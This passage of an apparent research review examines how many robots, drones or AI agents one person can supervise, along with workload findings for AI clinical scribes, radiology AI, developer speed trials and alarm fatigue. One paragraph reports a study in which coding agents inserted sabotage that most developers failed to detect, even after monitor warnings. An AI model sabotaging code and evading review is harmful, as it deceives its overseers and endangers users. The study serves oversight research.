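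Trust also affects neglect time. Olsen and Wood first measured how long each robot could run by itself, but people left the robots alone for less time than that. They stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, or gave it short trips because they doubted it could manage a long one. Their caution may have hurt their performance in the maze, but supervisors of real machines have more reason to be cautious because those machines can crash.

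A later search and rescue experiment, *Plan or not* (2014), measured the share of time people spent on a remote robot while they also solved puzzles. The results implied a fan-out of 1.66, or 2.30 if the robot could plan for itself. Fan-out is the inverse of the share of time a robot takes up, so these figures correspond to about 60% and 43% of a person's time. The fan-out figures are extrapolations and do not show that anyone could run two robots well.

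### Drones, missiles and swarms

Dixon, Wickens and Chang (2005), in *Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, had 36 licensed pilots fly simulated missions with one drone and with two. The pilots had to navigate, search for targets and watch for system failures. Sound alerts and an autopilot each improved performance overall. The autopilot also helped pilots find targets, presumably because they no longer had to watch the flight controls. How many drones one person can handle therefore depends partly on which tasks the automation takes over.

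In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007), 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles that they could redirect in flight. With 16 missiles, the operators did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had poorer situation awareness. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that performance is likely to suffer once operators are busy more than 70% of the time.

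The 70% threshold leaves almost a third of the operator's time free, and the queueing example suggests why some spare time is necessary. A developer with four agents is busy 69% of the time, and already has an agent waiting more often than the simple formula predicts. But the threshold is a rule of thumb from one type of task. An operator could be busy 50% of the time and still miss a critical failure if two missiles needed decisions in the same few seconds.

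Operators can direct far more robots if they command them in groups. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested this in its OFFSET programme, which held field exercises at army training sites built to resemble towns. *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on one team's commander in the final exercise. An algorithm estimated the commander's overall workload from five components. The estimate often crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions with a swarm of about 100 ground and air robots.

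This does not amount to a fan-out of 100 in the sense of Olsen and Goodrich's formula, because someone who sends 20 robots to surround a building makes one decision and the robots work out their own movements. Losing one robot from a swarm also matters less than losing one of five drones with separate missions. Although the missions succeeded, the commander was frequently overloaded and may have had little capacity left for an unexpected problem. Results from a single team also can't show how most operators would cope.

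In *From One to Many* (2024), a laboratory study of robot swarms, people who controlled larger active groups had a higher cognitive load but also a stronger sense of flow, the feeling of being absorbed in a task. Cutting the number of active robots might therefore ease the load but make the task less engaging, which is a disadvantage when underload is also a risk.

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents which adapt and delegate work to one another weaken a military operator's understanding of the system, leave less time to intervene and add to the work of supervising it. They reviewed 240 testing practices but did not assess how to test whether an operator can supervise such a system, because that requires experiments with people.

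### Developers with several coding agents

The most detailed experiment on people who supervise several AI agents comes from Microsoft. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, first interviewed 14 coworkers with extensive experience of running more than two AI coding sessions in parallel. Most typically ran two to four sessions, and eight typically ran three. Each person's maximum in ordinary use was between three and eight, although one person had also delegated small jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud.

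The developers started extra sessions mainly to fill the time they had spent idle while an agent worked. One who ran five or six sessions was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". Parallel sessions made up 45% of the group's coding on average, nearly as much as single sessions with AI.

All 14 developers said that coordinating and monitoring the sessions took effort. They forgot what they had asked an agent to do, lost track of which window held which job, and found agents stopped on unanswered questions. They most consistently missed questions and errors, the signals that needed the quickest response. In Cummings and Mitchell's terms, the agents were waiting because their supervisors had lost situation awareness.

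The developers coped by planning which jobs could run together, keeping agents away from each other's files, writing notes to restore context, arranging windows to keep every session visible, and watching for signs that an agent needed help. These precautions did not always work. One developer found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the jobs one after another would have.

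Long and colleagues built a tool called ParallelPilot to support the same practices. Its planning screen shows which jobs depend on each other or change the same file. A logger records what each agent does and writes short summaries. A dashboard shows which agents are running, and an agent's card blinks if the agent stalls, hits an error or asks a question.

Sixteen other Microsoft employees then tested the tool in August 2026. All had some experience with parallel agents, but 15 described themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced. Each had 20 minutes to complete six programming tickets with ParallelPilot and 20 minutes for six tickets in a different project without it. Both times they used GitHub Copilot and could open as many sessions as they liked. The researchers varied whether participants used ParallelPilot first or second and which project they used it on. The two projects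 were similar on most measures of difficulty.

The participants gave ratings from 1 to 7. In the last column, "yes" means that the difference remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 | Yes |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 | Yes |
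| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 | Yes |
| Rated effort of tracking agents | 4.63 | 2.75 | Yes |
| Rated disruption from switching | 4.50 | 2.69 | Yes |
| Noticing when an agent finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 | Yes |
| Knowing what each agent was working on | 4.00 | 5.06 | Borderline |
| Feeling in control | 3.94 | 4.31 | No |
| Success in redirecting an agent | 3.94 | 4.13 | No |
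| Trust in the output | 4.50 | 4.69 | No |

Throughput rose by 63%, and the number of people who finished all six tickets rose from 8 to 14. Participants also thought they could comfortably supervise 4.0 agents with the tool, compared with 2.6 without it, but they formed this opinion after 20 minutes of work, and the study did not test it.

Long and colleagues wrote their own workload questions instead of using the NASA-TLX, so the scores are not comparable with those in most other workload studies. The questions covered tracking, switching and bookkeeping, but not how hard it was to judge the agents' code. Since people also ran one more agent and finished more tickets with the tool, their total workload could have stayed the same while its sources changed.

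The 63% rise in throughput is also less certain than it appears. Participants did not have to review code or merge the agents' changes in either condition, and these tasks can take much of a developer's time. The researchers checked that the code contained the changes people reported, but did not measure its quality. Participants also watched a five-minute video about the five practices before using the tool, so some of the benefit may have come from the advice. However, of the eight people who used ParallelPilot first, six said they applied what they had learned when they worked without it, which would have narrowed the gap between the conditions.

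Better planning may have mattered more than the dashboard. People whose planning ratings improved more tended to have larger gains in throughput, with a correlation of 0.62. Improvements in monitoring were not clearly related to throughput, only to how efficient people felt. These are exploratory results from 16 people, and the researchers tested only the complete tool, so the results can't establish what each part contributed.

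The study was so small that it could have missed a small improvement in perceived control. Still, with the dashboard, people rated their awareness of when an agent needed them more than two and a half points higher, but their feeling of control less than half a point higher. A plausible explanation from the interviews is that searching through windows to find out what was happening had refreshed people's memory of the work. The dashboard made that search unnecessary, and one participant described "giving up my internal representation" of the work. Developers can see from a blinking card that an agent has stopped, but they still need to understand the code to correct the agent.

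Other research also suggests that supervising an agent involves more than checking its status. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with their usual agents and divided the supervision into seven stages. One is waiting, and the others include planning, teaching the agent, reviewing its work and fixing code by hand. This work all belongs in interaction time, so a developer who times only the final review will overestimate fan-out. The study did not compare different numbers of agents.

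*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a person who approves an agent's steps must hold its goals, plan, current state and earlier actions in working memory, a load that current interfaces are not designed to support. The paper does not measure this load, but its argument helps explain why even experienced developers in the Microsoft interviews mostly stayed at two to four sessions.

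### Reading what the agents write

Coding agents generate text six to nine times faster than the average adult reads. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or Codex for their own work. While generating text, Claude models produced a median of 46.8 tokens per second and Codex models 33.9. A token is about three quarters of a word. Long and colleagues compare these speeds with an average adult reading speed of 238 words per minute, or about 5.3 tokens per second.

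That comparison exaggerates the problem. The output includes reasoning that developers don't see, which made up 41% of the Codex tokens. Agents also spend time running tests and commands, during which they generate no text. Comparing whole requests avoids some of these difficulties. Long and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that a typical task produces about 3,200 words, which would take 13 minutes to read at the average speed. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent took 4.3 minutes on average to complete a request.

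Putting these numbers into the fan-out formula gives 4.3 / 13.4 + 1, or 1.3. Someone who read everything could barely keep up with one agent. To look after three, the developer could spend only about two minutes on each visit, enough to read about 500 of the 3,200 words. This is only a rough estimate, because the figures come from different groups of developers and the 3,200 words may include code, which usually takes longer to read than prose. Even so, people who keep three agents busy must be leaving most of the text unread.

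Reading selectively can be sensible, since a developer may learn more from a failed test or a few changed lines than from the agent's account of how it found a file. But the developer has to know which parts matter, and an agent's summary may leave out the mistake. Long and colleagues cite an experiment by Ye and colleagues (2026) in which more than 100 developers worked with coding agents that inserted sabotage, and 94% of the developers failed to detect it. Even when a monitoring system gave an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code. The experiment tested deliberate sabotage, so it did not measure how often developers miss ordinary bugs.

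The time agents take also varies greatly. In Zhu and colleagues' data, half of all requests involved at most two tool uses, such as reading a file or running a command, but the average was almost 11 and the top 1% involved at least 113. A developer with three agents may therefore get three results in a minute and then nothing for 15 minutes. Neither the 4.3-minute average nor the formula reflects this variation.

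### Which errors the person catches

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) provides some evidence of how well a supervisor catches agents' mistakes, which experiments that count finished jobs can't show. The evidence comes from three scientific experiments in which a person worked with a lead agent and several other agents. The person caught 12% of the other agents' errors in the first two experiments and 26% in the third. The lead agent made 45% to 61% of all the recorded errors, but also caught 41% to 48%.

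These percentages do not measure how well the person detects errors alone, because an agent may have corrected many errors before the person could look. They also leave out errors that nobody found. The work was not a controlled comparison, so it can't show whether the person would have caught more errors with fewer agents.

The person and the agents also tended to find different kinds of errors. Agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical and scientific sense. The person's errors were mostly slips, inaccurate estimates and misreadings of the experiment's status. In the third experiment, the person said that the team had not yet collected any data, and the lead agent corrected this after finding the files on disk.

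## Trials of machine-learning tools in real work

A doctor who signs a note drafted by software supervises one machine and can read everything it writes, unlike a developer with three coding agents. The software reduces the doctor's workload only if reading and correcting the draft takes less effort than writing the note. Researchers have tested whether machine-learning tools save effort in clinics, hospitals and software projects, mostly by timing the work and asking people how hard it felt.

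### Scribes that write clinical notes

An ambient AI scribe records the conversation between a clinician and a patient and drafts the visit note, which the clinician corrects and signs. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial of two scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot and Nabla, at the University of California, Los Angeles. For two months from November 2024, 238 physicians in 14 specialties used one of the scribes or worked without one. The table compares each scribe group with the physicians who had none, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

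| Measure | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent writing notes | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Task load, from 0 to 400 | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion, from 0 to 4 | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |

Only Nabla saved a detectable amount of time. According to the trade magazine 24x7, its users spent 41 seconds less on each note than before, but physicians in the control group, who had no scribe, also became 18 seconds faster. Without that control group, Nabla would have appeared to save the full 41 seconds.

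DAX users reported a lower task load even though they saved no detectable time. The difference was 40 points out of 400 on a four-item questionnaire related to the NASA-TLX, which is equivalent to 10 points out of 100. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026), a review of 21 studies, appears to treat it as 40 points out of 100, which makes the benefit look four times as large.

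The physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, which probably diluted any effect. They also knew which group they were in, so some may have rated their work as easier because they liked the tool or expected it to help.

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes the results of the second randomised trial, which took place at the University of Wisconsin and lasted 24 weeks. All 66 practitioners eventually received a scribe made by Abridge, starting in one of three randomly assigned waves. Those still waiting served as the comparison group.

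In a multistate trial of ambient AI scribes, burnout scores, which combined exhaustion with feeling detached from other people, fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. The share of practitioners with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Professional fulfilment, the trial's other main outcome, rose modestly, but the increase was not statistically significant, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

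Practitioners also spent about 20 minutes less on notes per eight-hour day. The evidence that they worked less after hours is weaker. Converting the computer logs to a standard working day produced some implausibly extreme values, and after Afshar and Baumann removed the top 3%, the reduction was 11 minutes a day and no longer statistically significant. In interviews with ten of the practitioners, after-hours work was described as "rare" since they had started using the scribe. But these ten used the software for most of their visits, so they may have gained more than the average, and their impressions are weaker evidence than the logs.

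Gong and colleagues combined the two trials with a third study and estimated that AI reduces work exhaustion by 0.35 points. The effect in a new setting would probably fall between a reduction of 1.03 points and an increase of 0.33 (the prediction interval), so another clinic might see no benefit. The pooled estimate is also hard to interpret because the third study tested AI drafts of replies to patients, not a scribe.

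Shorter or less controlled studies have reported larger benefits. In *Impact of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Cognitive Load*, Gong and colleagues had 40 clinicians work one clinic session with an AI scribe and one without, in random order. The clinicians' combined score on three NASA-TLX scales was 47% lower with the scribe (118) than without it (221). However, a single session mostly captures first impressions, and the clinicians were a convenience sample. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that the share of clinicians with burnout dropped from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days, but the study had no control group.

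Clinicians may also overestimate how much time a scribe saves. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a pilot in which most clinicians said they saved hours a week outside clinic. The computer logs showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day in note writing, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the true gap may be wider, because the logs covered only the clinicians who used the scribe most, and they should have saved more time than the rest. Burnout did not change significantly in the pilot.

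### Errors that clinicians have to catch

An AI scribe's draft can contain errors that harm a patient. In the Los Angeles trial, physicians said they "occasionally" found clinically significant inaccuracies. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot in 2024 at the University of California, Davis, in which physicians graded 356 drafts of notes from their own visits.

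| Type of error | Share of drafts |
|---|---|
| Left out something the physician would have included | 18.0% |
| Made up something that nobody had discussed | 11.5% |
| Included or misattributed something by accident | 9.3% |
| Showed possible bias against a group of patients | 1.1% |

About two-thirds of the drafts had no errors that concerned the physician, and most of the errors were mild or moderate. But 19 drafts, or 5.3%, contained an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft included an instruction that was not part of the plan, to start aspirin for ankle pain. Another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. At this rate, a doctor who used the scribe for 20 visits a day would have to catch about one serious error daily.

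Omissions were the most common type of error and are probably the hardest to catch. Doctors can recognise a false diagnosis when they read it in the draft, but they have to recall a missing symptom from the visit. The physicians graded their drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit and might have forgotten some details by then, so the true rate of omissions could be higher. Doctors also leave things out of notes they write themselves, and Taylor and colleagues did not compare the drafts with such notes.

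Doctors varied widely in how much they edited the drafts. Across 960 notes, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and signed 15% of the notes without changing anything. One physician changed 1.9% of the words on average and another changed 69.3%. An unedited note doesn't prove careless reading, since many drafts needed no correction. The editing records therefore can't show whether the physician who changed 1.9% received good drafts or read them inattentively.

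Researchers also disagree about how good the drafts are. In a Veterans Health Administration study, 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the same recordings of five standardised visits (UW Medicine, 2026). The AI notes scored up to 23 points lower than the clinicians' on a 50-point scale (epocrates, *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care*, 2026). The Wisconsin notes scored much better, averaging 4.4 out of 5 for accuracy across nearly 8,000 notes, but a language model graded them. It may overlook the kinds of error that another language model makes, so the scores from human graders deserve more weight.

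These studies show that checking is necessary, but not how much effort it takes. Gong and colleagues found that none of the 21 studies in their review had used a validated instrument to measure the burden of checking or the tendency to check too little. The lower task-load scores suggest that checking and writing together felt easier than writing alone, but the scores would also fall if clinicians checked less than they should.

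### Drafted replies to patients

Doctors spend much of their computer time answering messages from patients, and some hospitals now use AI to draft the replies. None of the following studies randomly assigned doctors to use the drafts, so their results are less certain than those of the scribe trials, but they have the advantage of timing reading and writing separately.

At UC San Diego Health, physicians with access to AI-drafted replies spent longer reading messages, and their reply time did not change. The study, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, covered 122 physicians. According to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, 25 of them received the drafts immediately, 27 received them later, and 70 served as a comparison group. The analysis included 10,679 replies. Replies became significantly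 longer. Physicians liked the drafts as a compassionate starting point and often kept the pleasantries while rewriting the substance.

In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, doctors at a hospital where staff don't work in English used the draft as a template for 58% of messages. Those who kept a good part of it finished writing sooner than those who started from a blank page. But they took longer to act after reading the message, and their total time in the inbox stayed about the same. They most likely took longer to act because they also had to read the draft and decide whether it was a good reply.

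A tool can make work feel less burdensome without making it faster. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* reports a five-week pilot in which reading, writing and total reply times stayed the same. But clinicians' task-load scores fell from 61.3 to 47.3, according to Gong and colleagues, and emotional exhaustion also fell. One explanation in the paper is that editing may be less taxing than writing.

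That explanation is plausible, but it probably doesn't account for the whole improvement. Clinicians used the drafts for only 20% of messages, and making those easier to answer would be unlikely to reduce the load of the whole inbox by almost a quarter. The pilot had no control group, and 30% of participants did not answer the second survey, so enthusiasm for the tool may explain part of the change.

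The broader literature also shows that perceived burden and time spent do not always change together. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, most of which used simulated or anonymised messages. In live pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them. Time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened. The drafts therefore seem to replace some writing with checking, which takes about as long but which many clinicians prefer.

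### Radiology: fewer images to read or more opinions to check

AI can reduce or increase radiologists' workload, depending on how a hospital uses its output. In many European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. Using AI to replace some of those readings reduces their work, but asking radiologists to consider the AI's output in addition to making their own assessment adds to it.

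In a Swedish randomised trial of breast screening, using AI to replace some of the radiologists' readings reduced the screen-reading workload by 44.3%, according to interim results for 80,033 women summarised in *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the full results for about 106,000 women. AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI, and did not raise more false alarms.

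The 44.3% figure is based on the number of readings, not on how tired radiologists are at the end of the day. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that replacing one of the two readers in Norway would halve the screen-reading workload but have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload. Each reading takes 30 to 60 seconds, and the same radiologists also examine women with symptoms. If AI takes over the quick, normal images, the remaining work may be more demanding on average.

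In Germany, radiologists kept reading all the images but had AI labels to guide them. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* gives the median reading times:

- 16 seconds for examinations that the AI had tagged as normal
- 30 seconds for examinations that it had left unclassified
- 99 seconds for "safety net" examinations, in which the AI asked the radiologist to take another look at something suspicious

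The researchers could not time the radiologists who worked without AI, so the 16 seconds may mean that normal images are quick to read, that the label made radiologists look less carefully, or both. Looking less carefully could be reasonable. The AI tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal, and the researchers estimated that if nobody had read these, the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. Radiologists who read them may therefore be doing a lot of monitoring for little benefit. The Norwegian paper interprets the European Union's AI Act as requiring human oversight of AI decisions in health care, which may keep radiologists doing this monitoring.

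A second opinion adds work even when each case is quick. In the GEMINI study (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*), AI flagged 1,345 cases (12.4%) for an additional look after the routine reading. Radiologists dismissed all but 55. Of those 55 women, 11 had cancer, so the hospital found one more cancer for every 122 extra looks.

The paper argues that these extra readings did not increase overall reading time, because radiologists handled about 90% of them at least as fast as a routine examination, which takes 59 seconds on average. This doesn't follow, since even a quick extra reading adds time. At 59 seconds each, 1,345 of them would take 22 hours. The paper itself estimates that workload rose by 6%. A stricter setting would have flagged 896 cases, raised workload by 4% and still found 10 of the 11 additional cancers. Finding all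 11 may well justify 22 hours of work, but a hospital that adds AI in this way should plan for the time.

The extra work can be much greater when the images are complicated. Gong and colleagues describe a German study of software that marks suspicious areas on prostate scans. Reading time for complex cases rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes, but NASA-TLX workload scores did not change. The study compared 91 cases before and after the hospital introduced the software, so something other than the AI may have contributed to the increase. In the Los Angeles study of DAX, by contrast, task load fell but time did not. Researchers need to measure time and workload separately because neither reliably predicts the other.

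### How fast developers felt and how fast they were

The clearest evidence that people can misjudge how AI affects their speed comes from software developers. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025 (METR, 2026). Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The trial covered 246 tasks, according to *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* (2026). Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

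METR (2026) later reported that the developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average, which means they believed it had saved them about 20%. On a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, a typical developer spent 119 minutes with it and believed the task had taken about 80. Outside experts were no more accurate, and those in economics forecast a saving of 39% and those in machine learning 38%, according to an excerpt from the trial's abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

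One possible explanation is that people judge time partly by effort. Waiting for a tool and reading its output may feel easier than writing code, so time seems to pass faster. The timings can't be used to test this idea, but it would fit the finding that the clinicians felt less burdened by their inboxes without spending less time on them.

The 19% slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about the much more capable agents that developers use now. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The ten returning developers were 18% faster with AI (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the newcomers were 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower). Neither result is statistically significant.

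METR regards these figures as unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some of the most enthusiastic users stayed out of the experiment. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after being used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

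Supervising agents also makes the time spent on a task harder to measure. Some developers worked on an unrelated task while an agent ran. Suppose a developer spends five minutes giving instructions, does other work for 30 minutes while the agent runs, and then spends ten minutes reviewing the result. The job took 45 minutes from start to finish but only 15 minutes of the developer's attention. Which figure is right depends on whether the developer did anything useful in the other 30 minutes and how much time went into remembering where each task stood.

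There is no reliable trial of current tools, so the main evidence is developers' own reports, which the first trial showed can be badly wrong. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the gap between perceived and measured speed in the first trial.

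The survey respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was finding a slowdown. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since they come from different people and one concerns value while the other concerns speed. But the survey is better evidence of how developers feel about AI than of how fast they work, because it used a convenience sample and only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

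### How long the trials ran and where the time went

In these studies, ratings of effort and exhaustion usually improved more than measured time did. The ratings are less likely to be wrong than people's estimates of time saved, because doctors are the best judges of whether their work feels easier. Enthusiasm can still bias the ratings, since doctors know whether they have a scribe. One of the clearest reductions in workload came in the Swedish study, where the AI took over some of the readings entirely.

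Time saved by a tool gives workers rest only if other work doesn't fill it. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026) compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted AI scribes with 6,772 who did not, at five American academic health systems. The study was not randomised, and most of the adopters had volunteered, but it is much larger than the randomised trials and tracks how many patients each clinician saw.

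For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation but only 13.4 fewer minutes on the electronic record as a whole. The gap between these figures may be due to chance. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians used some of the time saved to check notes, answer messages or review test results, though the study did not measure this. Work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly. Adopters also saw 0.49 more patients a week than expected from the comparison with non-adopters.

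By a rough calculation, a clinician with 24 hours of scheduled appointments a week would save about 40 minutes on the electronic record, and half an extra 30-minute visit would take up about 15 of those minutes. None of the five health systems required clinicians to see more patients in return for a scribe, so an employer that did could use up the rest. In the before-and-after study of burnout, clinicians with a scribe were more likely to agree that they could add urgent patients to their schedule. This is good for patients, but some of the time saved on notes may go to more visits, each of which produces another draft to check.

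Some of the savings go to the employer. Afshar and Baumann report that after the trial, the number of Wisconsin clinicians with a remote human scribe fell from 250 to 35, which saved $4.4 million. Clinicians who lose a human scribe may not save any time. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes an emergency department where clinicians spent more time on notes with AI scribes than with human ones.

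The studies were also short. The Los Angeles trial ran for two months, the Wisconsin trial for 24 weeks and the pilot of drafted replies for five weeks. Rotenstein and colleagues' estimates were most reliable for the first five months after adoption. Five months is long enough for the novelty to fade somewhat, but perhaps not for the gradual loss of practice that Bainbridge described, or for a doctor who has signed thousands of sound notes to stop reading them closely.

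The tools also change during use. Afshar and Baumann point out that the vendor controls the scribe and can update it without notice, so the version in week 15 may differ from the one in week 2. Their team therefore checked its usage data every two weeks for sudden changes. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking how many notes doctors sign without editing. A rise in that number could mean that the drafts have improved or that doctors have become less careful. A hospital would have to compare some of the signed notes with the recordings to find out which.

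## Records of alarms, alerts and approval requests

System records are data that software stores automatically while people work. A hospital can use them to count how many drafted notes its doctors sign unedited. Bedside monitors, prescribing software and coding agents keep similar records. Unlike workload ratings, these logs can show how many signals arrived, how many got a response and, if someone checks the signals afterwards, how many were false. But they rarely show whether a person read an alert before closing it, or why they closed it.

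### How a good detector can give mostly false alerts

Suppose software checks 1,000 cases, of which 10 are faulty. It flags 9 of the faulty cases and, by mistake, 99 of the 990 sound ones. Although it catches 90% of the faults and wrongly flags only 10% of the sound cases, just 9 of its 108 alerts, or about 8%, point to a real fault.

This last percentage is the positive predictive value of the alerts. The 90% is the software's hit rate, which studies of medical alerts call its sensitivity (a different measure from *d′*). The table shows how changing one of the starting figures affects the alerts.

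| Change | Right alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| The software detects every fault | 10 | 99 | 9% |
| It flags 1% of sound cases instead of 10% | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |
| Only 0.1% of cases are faulty | 0.9 | 99.9 | 1% |

Detecting every fault would hardly reduce the share of false alerts, because most alerts come from cases with no fault. If a process improves so that faults are ten times rarer, and nobody adjusts the alarm, 99% of its alerts are false (last row), although the software works exactly as well as before.

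Ignoring some alerts can therefore be reasonable. If each takes five minutes to check, the original 108 alerts take nine hours, or one hour per fault. An hour is worth spending to catch a fault that could kill a patient, but not to catch a spelling mistake on a form. Answering all these alerts is worthwhile only if catching a fault is worth more than the effort of 12 checks.

Experience can also mislead people about an alarm's value. A flagged case is about 75 times as likely to be faulty as an unflagged one, but about a third of people who checked 12 of these alerts would find no fault and might conclude that the alarm was useless.

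Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, suggest that people may settle on a response rate close to the share of alarms that turn out to be real, a habit called probability matching. This is a poor compromise, because someone who answered 8% of these alerts at random would usually catch at most one of the nine detectable faults.

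### Alarms in intensive care

In the best-known count of hospital alarms, *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 patients in five intensive care units in San Francisco. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms over the 31 days of March 2013. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each occupied bed. A nurse looking after two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

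Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. A single patient produced 45% of these alarms, but the high rate of false alarms doesn't depend on that patient. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

The false alarm rate varied with the type of alarm, so a nurse who treated all the alarms as equally doubtful would be making a serious mistake. For ventricular bradycardia, an abnormally slow rhythm, 97% of alarms were false, compared with 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping.

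An alarm can also be true and still need no action. The monitors correctly detected 502 episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, but 334 of them came from one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Of the other 168, only 12 lasted at least 30 seconds, the length at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening.

Some alarms sounded because nobody had adapted the monitor's settings to the patient. One patient with a persistently irregular heartbeat had a heart rate of around 130 to 135, while the alarm limit was 130. The monitor gave more than 15,000 alarms for the high rate and another 15,000 for the irregular rhythm.

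Drew and colleagues did not measure how staff responded, so their count shows how many alarms there were but not how many people ignored. It is also old and comes from one hospital with one make of monitor. More recent reviews suggest that the problem persists. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* (Shah and Senapati, 2026) cites research in which only 10% to 20% of alarms needed intervention. It also cites 80 deaths among the alarm-related events that an American hospital accreditor recorded between 2009 and 2012. Not all of those deaths can be attributed to fatigue, because flat batteries and badly connected leads also cause monitoring to fail.

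Wearable monitors extend this kind of alarm to ordinary wards. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a scoping review from 2026, found 48 studies that examined alerts. The effects were mainly negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in 4, though these counts don't show how large the effects were. In some studies, people deliberately turned alarms off or avoided them.

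### Overload or learned irrelevance

Alarm fatigue means that people respond more slowly or less often to alarms after receiving many that needed no action. Shah and Senapati define it as desensitisation, but their definition assumes an explanation that researchers still have to test.

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for why people fail to respond to alerts. The overload explanation is that people receive more alerts than they have the time or mental capacity to sort. Alarm floods in industrial accidents are the extreme case, which is why process industries have standards that limit alarm rates. The desensitisation explanation is that people respond less to an alert the more often they have seen it, even when they have time to deal with it.

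The data came from 112 family doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York City between 2010 and mid-2013. Their software issued almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

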